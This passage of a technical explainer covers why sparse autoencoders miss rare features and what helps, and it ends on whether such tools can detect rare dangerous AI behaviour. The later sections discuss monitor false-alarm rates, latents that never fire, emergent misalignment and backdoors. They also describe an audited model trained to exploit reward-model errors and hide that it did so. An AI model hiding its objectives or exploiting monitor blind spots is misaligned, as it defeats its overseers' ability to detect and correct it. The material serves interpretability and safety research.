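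The frequency estimates are rough, because a text search for an element such as lead also counts other meanings of the word. And because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, it is unclear which text's frequencies matter. A concept that was rare in the model's training text may also have a weaker representation in the model.

The study doesn't show how the penalty affects the threshold, because all three SAEs used the same L1 weight. It also doesn't prove that competition is the cause. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE might have to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it. If so, too little training would also leave out the rarest concepts.

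### The recovery principle

The allocation model assumes that each latent represents one feature. But an SAE with too few latents could instead mix features, as in hedging, and recover none of them cleanly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently common features cannot be mixed in this way, a result they call the recovery principle.

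Number the features from most to least frequent, with frequencies p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and suppose the dictionary has m latents, fewer than n. The tail mass is the total frequency of the features beyond the m most common:

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ

The theorem guarantees that the SAE recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of features. A feature is recovered if some latent's direction is close to the feature's and some latent fires on nearly the same inputs. A stricter standard for "close" requires a larger C.

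The proof compares the best possible loss with the loss of an SAE that misses feature i. A dictionary with the m most common features would leave only the tail unexplained, so the best possible loss is at most proportional to T(m). Missing feature i would add an error roughly proportional to pᵢ. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), an SAE that misses the feature cannot have a near-optimal loss.

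The main assumptions are:

- exactly K features are active on each input, and their strengths vary over the full range of combinations;
- whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability;
- sparse combinations of the directions remain distinguishable from one another;
- the SAE uses the right K and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

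The last assumption rules out slow learning and widespread dead latents, because both would keep the loss high. The principle therefore applies only to competition in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths. It shows that an SAE won't miss common features, but it doesn't prove that the SAE will miss the rest.

The guarantee can also be weak. If frequencies are proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. With 65,536 latents, it covers 256 features times an unknown constant. Under Zipf's law, the tail mass is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of features to latents, so even with C = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the dictionary has at least 37% as many latents as there are features. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees.

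A second theorem covers families of features in which a specific feature, such as the word "short", is active only when a more general one, such as "starts with S", is also active. It guarantees that large enough dictionaries have latents that fire for both. But it assumes the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. This rules out absorption, because subtracting part of the specific feature's strength from the general latent would sometimes give a negative number.

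Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They used embeddings from two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, whereas most SAE studies use token-by-token activations.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions in one embedding model and 69% in the other had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. The latents that fired most often were the most likely to reappear, as the principle predicts.

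SAEs trained on different data should also share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method whose directions are always perpendicular.

The last prediction is that large SAEs recover general and specific features together. Peng and colleagues tested this on letter prefixes, cities and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For the prefix "a", the score fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, so an L0 that was too low probably caused it, which is the problem *Sparse but Wrong* describes.

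These results are good evidence that the directions SAEs find are not arbitrary. But agreement between SAEs does not prove that they are right, since training rewards all of them for merging "short" with "starts with S". The tests also could not check the formula, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or tail mass in a real model.

### Slow learning

A dictionary with a latent for every feature would still learn the rare ones more slowly. When a feature is absent, its latent should be silent, and a silent latent contributes nothing to the update of its direction. The average gradient is therefore p times the gradient on tokens where the feature is active. If nothing else changes, the error in the latent's direction shrinks as

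error after t steps = initial error × exp(−ηpt)

where η depends on the learning rate and the feature's strength. A feature active on one token in a million takes 10,000 times as long to reach the same accuracy as an equally strong one active on 1% of tokens.

The penalty has a smaller effect, which depends on a feature's strength rather than its frequency. A latent's direction is learned at a rate proportional to the latent's strength, and L1 lowers that strength from g to g − λ. With λ = 0.5, learning slows by 20% for a feature of strength 2.5 and by 83% for one of strength 0.6. A count penalty does not cause this slowdown once the latent fires.

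*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) proves a more general result for latents that are either on or off. When the latents' activations are held fixed and ordinary gradient descent updates the dictionary, the slowest part of the dictionary takes longer to learn than the fastest by at least the ratio of the most common latent's frequency to the rarest's. If the frequencies of K latents follow a power law, with the ith proportional to 1/i^α, this ratio is at least K^α. For 16,384 latents under Zipf's law (α = 1), it is at least 16,384. The paper's method, BeFOND, aims to remove this dependence on frequency.

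Most SAEs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradients. This helps only partly, because as a feature becomes rarer, its average gradient falls in proportion to p, while the typical size, a root mean square, falls in proportion to √p. The average update is therefore still proportional to √p. Assuming Adam's scaling stays fixed near the correct dictionary, Vafaii and colleagues derive a ratio of at least K^(α/2), or 128 in the same example.

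This help probably runs out for extremely rare features. With Adam's usual settings, a single gradient after a long run of zero gradients moves a weight about 32 times as far as one ordinary step, no matter how long the run was. If a latent is active in fewer than about one training step in 1,000, it again learns at a speed roughly proportional to its frequency. Each step uses a batch of many tokens, so this limit applies to features much rarer than one token in 1,000.

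Longer training helps, but rare features require very large amounts of data. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would appear about 40,000 times in that run, but one active on one token in a billion only about 40 times.

Gao and colleagues also found that on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew in proportion to n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Training with 16 times as many latents would need only about six times as many tokens, so if L0 stays the same, the average latent would fire 62% fewer times during training. They note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. Rare features also contribute so little to the average loss that it can appear to have converged before the SAE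 has learned them.

### How latents die

If a latent never fires, its encoder weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. It can recover only if other parameters change or the researcher adds a special training signal. Each sparsity rule can stop a latent from firing in a different way.

Under L1, a latent can die before it has learned a feature. Suppose its direction has a similarity of 0.2 to a feature of strength 2. Activating the latent reduces the error by at most 0.4 per unit of activation, but with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.5, so training pushes the activation towards zero. Latents for rare features are probably at greater risk, because most of their early activations may be false alarms, which add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026)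 shows that the penalty alone can kill latents. In an image generator's SAE that began with no dead latents, the highest of four L1 weights killed about 80% of the latents. Gated SAEs carry a similar risk because they apply L1 to the gate.

In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent is dead if its pre-activations are always below its threshold. Training adjusts the threshold only when a pre-activation is close to it, so if they are all well below the threshold, the reconstruction error neither lowers the threshold nor raises the pre-activations.

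Under TopK, a latent never fires if at least k others always have larger pre-activations, even when its own are positive. A latent for a rare feature needs a large pre-activation only on the few tokens where the feature occurs, so rarity alone doesn't stop it from firing. But before the latent has learned the feature's direction, its pre-activations on those tokens may be too small to reach the top k.

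Adam can kill latents under any of these rules. When a latent fires after a long gap, Adam makes a large update, which can push the latent's readings so low that it never fires again. Latents for rare features go the longest without firing, so this cause of death is the one most directly tied to rarity.

Some latents are dead before training starts, for reasons unrelated to the penalty. If the average activation vector μ is far from zero, it adds a constant to each latent's reading:

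reading = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here w is the latent's list of encoder weights, and the encoder's constants start at zero. If the first term is very negative, no input can make the reading positive. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the list of standard deviations, one for each entry of the activation vector. For random starting weights and 100,000 test inputs, they derive

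share of latents with no positive reading = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and it can never exceed 50%. TopK is far more vulnerable, because latents with the largest constants take most of the places on every input. For 8,192 latents with 64 active, a similar formula predicts that 94% are dead at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15.

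The predictions held up well across 454 combinations of models and layers. γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that had no positive reading and 0.89 with the share that TopK silenced. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures and has a γ of about 15, 98% of latents were dead at the start. Subtracting the average activation vector first reduced this to under 5%, which is strong evidence that the offset was the cause.

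This problem seems less important for language models. With 8,192 latents, Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tested. The 65% of latents that were dead in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE may have more to do with its size and training. Some of those latents may just have fired rarely, because the team counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on 10 million tokens. A latent that fires at random on an average of one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of being counted as dead.

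Dead latents make rare features more likely to be missed, even when they are dead for reasons unrelated to rarity, because fewer latents remain to represent the model's features. If all 34 million latents had been alive and the frequency rule still held, a concept would have needed to appear only about once in 34 million tokens, rather than once in 12 million, to have an even chance of getting its own latent.

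Synthetic data can help to separate the causes. Vafaii and colleagues used a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features and trained SAEs with the same number of latents, so no feature had to go without one. They then measured how well the SAEs detected the rarest quarter of the features. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| SAE | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
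| L1 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 |

The L1 SAE detected rare features best of the four, despite its shrinkage. F1 measures only whether a latent fires, so errors in activation strength don't lower it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the SAEs also differed in L0, from 20 for Matryoshka to 45 for JumpReLU.

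About half of JumpReLU's latents were dead, which explains many of its misses. In one run with restarts for dead latents, a lower L0 and a different learning-rate schedule, only 367 were dead and the F1 score rose to 0.729. But dead latents cannot explain most of the L1 SAE's errors. Even if each of its 149 dead latents had caused it to miss one rare feature, those misses would make up less than 4% of the 4,096 features in the rarest quarter.

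Slow learning, mixed directions and the limits of the one-pass encoder are all possible causes of the remaining errors. None of these features was rare by the standards of a language model. The least frequent were active on about one example in 2,000, so each appeared roughly 100,000 times during training.

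## What helps a dictionary learn rare features?

Each remedy addresses a different cause. A wider dictionary reduces competition for latents, training on specialised text makes a rare feature appear more often, revival methods put dead latents back to use, and a different update rule helps the dictionary learn faster from few examples. However, most of the tests used features that would count as common in a language model.

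| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Evidence on rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents and data | Competition for latents | Compute grows faster than width | Good, for named concepts in one large model |
| Ensembles of SAEs | Competition for latents | Several SAEs to train and run | No direct test |
| Specialised text | Low frequency | Needs examples of the subject | Moderate, in small models |
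| Tilted loss | Low weight in the average loss | Higher average error, less stable training | Weak |
| Auxiliary loss, resampling | Dead latents | Small | Good on synthetic data, alongside other changes |
| BeFOND | Slow learning, interference | 12 to 14 times the training time | Strong on synthetic data only |

### The price of width

A dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to learn a concept that appears once per billion tokens, according to the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. If 7% of latents were dead, as in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, it would need 1.08 billion in total. With activation vectors of 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, its encoder and decoder would hold about 9 trillion weights, over 1,000 times as many as that language model has.

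The dictionary would also need more data. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. A billion-latent dictionary is about 65 times as wide as Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents. If their trend for GPT-4 continued, the larger dictionary would need 15 times as many tokens, or 600 billion, and about 1,000 times the compute. The concept would then appear about 600 times during training.

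Even that may be optimistic, because Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. Each example of a rare feature would therefore move its latent less in a larger dictionary. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. When Templeton and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Scaling dictionaries this way gives the average latent fewer examples as compute increases.

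Extra width can also make individual latents less useful. Vafaii and colleagues evaluated Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 113 classification tasks, using the single best latent for each task. The table compares SAEs with similar L0:

| Latents | Accuracy at an L0 of 19 to 22 | Accuracy at an L0 of 67 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| 65,000 | 73.6% | 76.5% |
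| 262,000 | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 million | 70.3% | 75.3% |

Absorption increases with width, so it would produce this decline. Tuning L0 for each width removes the decline, but accuracy still improves little. The accuracy of BatchTopK SAEs rose by only 0.6 percentage points between 16,000 and 524,000 latents. These tasks do not single out rare properties, so they show how width affects accuracy on general concepts. Templeton and colleagues kept finding rarer concepts as they enlarged their dictionaries.

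### Several SAEs instead of one

Another way to add latents is to combine SAEs. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested two methods with eight SAEs each. Naive bagging trains the SAEs from different random starting weights and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones. In principle, boosting should help rare features compete for latents, because the first SAE has already captured most of the common ones. But boosting doesn't make rare features appear more often, so it doesn't address slow learning.

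On Gemma 2 2B, boosting explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with as many latents. Its directions were also more reproducible. Their average similarity to the closest direction from another training run was 0.58, compared with 0.27 for the single SAE. Later SAEs in the sequence seemed to learn more specific latents. In Pythia-160m, for example, a latent from the first SAE responded to programming terms in general, while one from the last responded to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

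Better reconstruction did little to improve concept detection. With one latent per concept, boosting scored higher than the single SAE on two of four tasks, the same on one and lower on the other, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Gadgil and colleagues did not measure whether the ensembles found more rare features.

### Making a rare feature common

A latent's value and its learning speed are both proportional to how often its feature is active. If a feature is active on one token in a million in general text but one in a thousand in physics papers, training on physics papers makes both 1,000 times greater.

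In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used this idea to build specialised SAEs. They started with a small sample of text on the chosen subject, searched the language model's training corpus for similar documents, and fine-tuned a general SAE on those documents with the usual L1 loss.

One study used a 9,200-token physics sample to select 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. At the same L0, its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions on physics text less than those of an SAE fine-tuned on general web text. Searching for this text by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when the test text had a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics instructions, which suggests overfitting.

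To test for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten next tokens that each latent's direction most promotes. The specialised SAE's lists covered a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. This is indirect evidence, because a latent can promote a word without firing reliably when the corresponding concept is present.

In a practical test on gender bias, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, then removed the latents that contributed most to its use of gender. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, however, the two kinds of SAE gave almost equal accuracy, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

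The specialised SAEs helped more when the general ones had lost seven eighths of their latents. In that case, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 57.1% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialised ones. Fine-tuning can evidently restore missing latents with little data, since it used only 8 million tokens, which the researchers selected using five example biographies. But gender is not a rare feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about the hardest cases.

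Fine-tuning doesn't add latents, so the SAE may lose some general ones as it specialises. Gadgil and colleagues describe SAE Boost, a 2025 method that avoids this by keeping the original SAE and training a second one on its errors in the chosen subject. They also suggest combining specialised SAEs into an ensemble. All these methods require the researcher to know which subject to look at, and Muhamed and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample can miss the relevant concepts.

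### Tilting the loss

The average loss gives a badly reconstructed token little weight if such tokens are rare. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of exp(t × loss on each token))

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average of the token losses. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose one token in a batch of 4,096 has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 1. That token has 0.02% of the weight in the update under the ordinary average, and 84% with t = 10.

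In SAEs with 64 latents on a model with a million parameters, a tilted loss reduced the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error, compared with an ordinary loss. Fine-tuning the physics SAE with a tilted loss made its latents cover more rare tokens than using specialised text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the latents also predicted their activity better, an improvement over the baseline that specialised SAEs had not shown without tilting.

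The latents also fired more broadly, so tilting improved coverage but made control less precise. Muhamed and colleagues add that it can make training slower and numerically unstable. A token can also have a high loss because of noise rather than a missing feature, and the tilted loss gives more weight to both. Nor can tilting increase the number of examples. A feature active on one token in a billion appears in only about one of every 244,000 batches of 4,096 tokens.

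### Reviving dead latents

An auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies this loss to the 256 dead latents with the largest readings on each token and weights it by 1/32. The error is a fixed target, so the loss does not directly change the active latents' directions. At most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method to dictionaries that share one sparsity budget across several layers.

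Resampling gives a dead latent new weights. In the version that *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out, the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a random input for each dead latent.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error on that input.
3. Point the latent's decoder direction along the error.
4. Set its encoder weights to a tenth of that direction and its constant to zero.

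The error may contain a missing rare feature, but it may also contain noise and parts of common features that the SAE reconstructed badly. A random sample of inputs is also unlikely to include a rare feature. If Templeton and colleagues had resampled all 22 million or so dead latents in their largest SAE this way, about 22 would have started from a token with a given feature that occurs once in a million tokens. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, the expected number is about 0.02.

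Synthetic data can show whether revived latents learn real features. Vafaii and colleagues improved three of the SAEs compared in the previous section. They added resampling to JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and MinFire to BatchTopK. MinFire reserves a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation. They also changed the L0 and lowered the learning rate near the end of training.

| SAE | F1 on the rarest quarter, before and after | Dead latents, before and after |
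|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.298, 0.585 | 1,672, 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187, 0.729 | 8,092, 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405, 0.846 | 5,159, 495 |

Each of the later figures comes from a single training run. Many latents clearly learned real rare features, because the F1 score compares them with the true ones. Several settings changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reviving dead latents. BatchTopK and Matryoshka ended with almost the same number of dead latents but very different F1 scores, so keeping latents alive is not enough for a high F1 score.

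MinFire may itself cause false activations. In this experiment it could take up 36% of the places in a batch. The rarest features were absent from about 60% of batches, and a correct latent should not fire in those batches. Vafaii and colleagues switched MinFire off for the last 10% of training, which gave the SAE some time to recover.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives similar evidence from language models. Without an auxiliary loss, 54% to 69% of latents were dead in ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, compared with at most 0.1% in SAEs that score latents by cosine similarity. On Qwen3-8B, the auxiliary loss kept at least 99% of latents alive in both designs and made their reconstructions almost equally good, but the cosine version still did 14.6% better at probing with a few latents.

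Dead latents are harder to revive at low L0. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw apparently dead latents persist at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, which the researchers took as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

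An auxiliary loss also fails when a large constant offset keeps latents' readings negative. Simon and colleagues found that it left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst cases, because it helps latents that lose the TopK competition but not those whose readings are always negative. Subtracting the average activation vector works better and adds almost no computation. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE trained with this subtraction found more biological concepts than one trained without it that had four times as many latents.

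### Rescaling the updates

BeFOND changes both how the tool finds active latents and how it learns their directions. Instead of using an encoder, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on for a given input, subtracting what the other latents already explain. In the earlier example with u₁, u₂ and v, the false latent v has a reading of 1.2. Once u₁ and u₂ are on, each accounts for 0.6 of that reading, leaving nothing to support v.

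BeFOND learns the directions with a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution of data. For an isolated latent, this means dividing the ordinary update by the latent's frequency p. The frequency then cancels in the previous section's formula, so the error after t steps is the initial error × exp(−ηt).

With many latents, BeFOND divides by a matrix of how often each pair is expected to be active together. Vafaii and colleagues prove that all directions are then learned at the same rate, provided the expected pattern matches the inferred one and the inferred activations stay fixed during the update. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. The proof also concerns progress towards the best dictionary for the current batch, and that dictionary contains no information about features absent from the batch.

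On the synthetic data, BeFOND scored 0.952 on the rarest quarter of features, well above the best modified SAE, and averaged fewer than one dead latent. Rescaling is probably only part of the reason, because a Matching Pursuit SAE, which also infers latents step by step but has no such rescaling, scored 0.824. In a further test, natural updates recovered more features with less training than ordinary updates did, but Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately.

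They also trained BeFOND and BatchTopK on 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations and compared them with Gemma Scope. RAVEL measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The results are for dictionaries with 524,288 latents:

| Tool | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | RAVEL score |
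|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% | 81.7% | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 77.3% | 81.4% | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 77.4% | 81.1% | 0.756 |

BeFOND's clearest gain is on RAVEL, where it led at every width tested. Its single-latent probing accuracy also kept rising with width, from 77.1% at 16,384 latents to 78.9%. The probing differences are small, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents reached 78.1%.

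BeFOND matched the large Gemma Scope SAE's single-latent accuracy after training on about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma Scope used. BatchTopK came close with 50 million tokens, so scoring well on this measure seems to take little data. BeFOND's result doesn't show that it learns rare features from so few tokens, because a feature active on one token in a million would have appeared only about six times.

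BeFOND's current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on the same number of tokens. At the measured speed, training the largest version on 8 billion tokens would take about 92 days on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, compared with 6.5 days for BatchTopK. Whether BeFOND's advantage on rare features carries over to language models is still untested.

### Features absent from the training data

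None of these methods can help a dictionary learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. Extra latents and a tilted loss both need examples of the feature to work with. Resampling sets new directions using errors on training inputs, and a search for specialised text can return only documents in the corpus. A researcher could write new examples, but would first have to guess what the feature might be.

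The language model may have learned the feature anyway, because it usually trains on far more text than the SAE does. Gemma 2 2B trained on about 2 trillion tokens. A feature that occurred 1,000 times in that text would occur four times on average in 8 billion similar tokens. In 50 million, it would have about a 98% chance of not occurring at all.

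## Can these tools detect infrequent but dangerous behaviour?

An SAE can detect a dangerous behaviour only if it has a latent for a relevant feature, the latent fires when that feature is present, the latent's activation exceeds the alarm threshold, and the feature is really linked to the behaviour. Each distortion described so far threatens at least one of these conditions. Even when all four hold, the tool can raise more than a thousand false alerts for every real one if the behaviour is rare enough. Most published tests use behaviours that are common in the test data, so they leave this problem largely unexamined.

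### The four requirements

| Requirement | Main threats | Partial remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has a latent for the feature | Competition for latents, too few examples, dead latents, mixed directions | More latents, specialised text |
| The latent fires when the feature is present | Absorption, thresholds, stronger readings from other latents under TopK | A higher L0, an alarm on the reading instead of the strength |
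| Its strength exceeds the alarm level | L1 shrinkage, regression dilution | A recalibrated alarm |
| The feature has a real link to the behaviour | Wrong labels, false latents caused by overlap | Switching the latent off or on and watching the model |

A latent labelled "deception" may activate on text about deception but not when the model itself deceives a user.

Small failure rates also add up. If an SAE meets each requirement 90% of the time, given that it has met the previous ones, it catches only 66% of cases.

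Shrinkage is the easiest of these problems to correct. With Wright and Sharkey's settings, L1 lowers the strength of an isolated latent by 0.512, so a threshold of 1.488 flags exactly the tokens where the feature's true strength is above 2. A researcher who picks the threshold from labelled examples makes this correction without needing to know the size of the shrinkage.

The correction is less exact when directions overlap, because the shortfall then varies from token to token. With one other latent active, an alarm level of 1.488 corresponds to a true strength of 1.81 if the inner product of the two directions is 0.6, and 2.77 if it is −0.6.

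Changing the alarm threshold cannot recover a signal that the SAE has set to zero. Under the same L1 penalty, true feature strengths of 0.4 and 0 both become 0, so an alarm that caught the first would also go off on every token where the latent is inactive. TopK also sets a latent to zero when k other latents have higher activations, however strong its feature is.

One way around this is to base the alarm on the latent's value before the sparsity rule is applied. At that stage 0.4 can still be distinguished from 0, but the value also includes the interference that the rule was meant to remove. This doesn't help with absorption, because there the encoder's weights have changed and the value is close to zero even before the rule is applied.

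### Most alerts about rare behaviour are false

Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs on 1 token in 10 million, and a monitor catches 80% of cases and raises 1 false alarm per 10,000 tokens. In a billion tokens, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 real cases and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 1,250 is real.

The same calculation for other monitors shows that the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of cases caught:

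| Share of cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 per 10,000 tokens | 1 in 1,250 |
| 100% | 1 per 10,000 tokens | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 1 per million tokens | 1 in 13.5 |
| 40% | 1 per 10 million tokens | 1 in 3.5 |
| 80% | 1 per 12.5 million tokens | 1 in 2 |

A sparsity rule can cause false alarms. In the earlier TopK example, a token with 10 features and k = 32 gets at least 22 false latents. If these were spread evenly over 16,384 latents, each latent would fire falsely on about 1 such token in 745. Many of these activations would be weak, so raising the alarm threshold could exclude them, but it would also exclude weak signs of the real behaviour.

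A second, more careful check can make a noisy monitor useful. If it passes 80% of the real alerts and 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, 64 real alerts and 100 false ones remain from the billion tokens, so 39% of the remaining alerts are real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If fiction about hackers sets off both, the second removes fewer false alarms.

Bal recommends a similar role for SAEs. An active latent can flag a conversation for closer review, alongside filters on the model's output, but neither its activity nor its inactivity should trigger an automatic action.

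Monitors can also pool evidence over a whole conversation, which helps if the behaviour leaves traces on many tokens. Pooling helps less if false alarms come in clusters, as they probably do when a latent responds to a topic that recurs throughout the text.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers often judge whether an SAE has found a feature by comparing the feature's direction with a latent's decoder direction, but the encoder determines whether the latent fires. Bal tested this difference in the 8-dimensional toy model, which had learned 22 of its 32 features.

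For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent whose direction was most similar to the feature's and ran the SAE on 500 inputs where only that feature was present. He then set the latent's strength to zero and measured how far the feature's own output fell, compared with the average change in the other outputs. A latent that never fires can't pass this test, because switching it off changes nothing. Bal calls such latents causally inert.

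| SAE | Latents tested | Never fired for their feature |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 13 (degraded) | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| TopK, k = 4 (good) | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| GPT-2 small, one layer | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Bal presents the 77% as a share of features that passed the usual similarity standard of 0.9, but names only one of the 17 as passing, at 0.92. Most of the others were poor matches. When he retrained the SAEs under stricter controls, 18 of the degraded SAE's latents passed the standard, and 3 of those 18 never fired.

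The two silent latents in the good SAE are a clearer warning, because their similarity to the features was above 0.999. Each represented two features with opposite directions but fired for only one of them. Bal could still steer the model with these latents. Forcing one to a negative strength, which the encoder can never produce, raised the missing feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. A latent can therefore pass a steering test but fail to detect a feature it represents.

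For GPT-2 small, Bal wrote eight prompts containing each of 83 concepts and eight without it, and estimated each concept's direction from the difference. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, a much lower threshold than in the toy model. One of those seven latents didn't fire on any of the eight prompts containing its concept, but a latent that fires on 20% of a concept's appearances would miss all eight 17% of the time. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share of latents that don't fire could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%, with 95% confidence.

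The other 76 concepts may matter more. Eight prompts give only a rough estimate of a concept's direction, so the SAE may still have had latents for these concepts despite their low similarity. But the same latent was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so an alarm that relied on the closest match would give the same result for all eight.

### Does a rare behaviour need its own latent?

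Under the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE needs about 10 million alive latents to have a 50% chance of including one for a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens. If this rule holds, an SAE of ordinary size will probably have no latent to monitor for a behaviour that rare.

The opposite view is that a rare behaviour can be a new combination of common features. A model that secretly sabotages a program might use features for deception, code and avoiding detection, all of which occur often in ordinary text. Even a small dictionary could have latents for these.

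Common latents make detection possible but increase the number of false alarms. Suppose a deception latent fires on 1 token in 10,000, including every time the dangerous behaviour occurs, which is on 1 token in 10 million. It would fire about 1,000 times for each real case. Someone who knew which latents to combine could require a second one, active on 1% of tokens, to fire as well. About 1 alert in 11 would then be a real case, if the two latents fired independently outside real cases.

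OpenAI's 2025 work on persona features supports the view that models reuse common features. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, made it misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers compared SAE latent activations before and after fine-tuning and found several latents that represented misaligned personas. The latent that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also fired on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

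Work on individual neurons suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had already learned during the model's original training. Their models included some with emergent misalignment and some with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

The results of Anthropic's hidden-objective audits are more mixed. The audits examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models favour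 it.

An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find the motive behind these habits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version of the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE revealed latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents.

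Both views were therefore partly right. Common latents exposed the symptoms, but no latent clearly represented the unusual idea that connected them. A different sparsity penalty would probably not have produced one, because the generic text contained no documents about the fictional study.

Neither the persona work nor the audits tested whether these tools can detect infrequent behaviour. The fine-tuned models misbehaved often, and an auditor could trigger the chocolate habit by asking for a recipe. An investigator has far fewer clues about where to look when a model misbehaves once in 10 million tokens.

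### Probes

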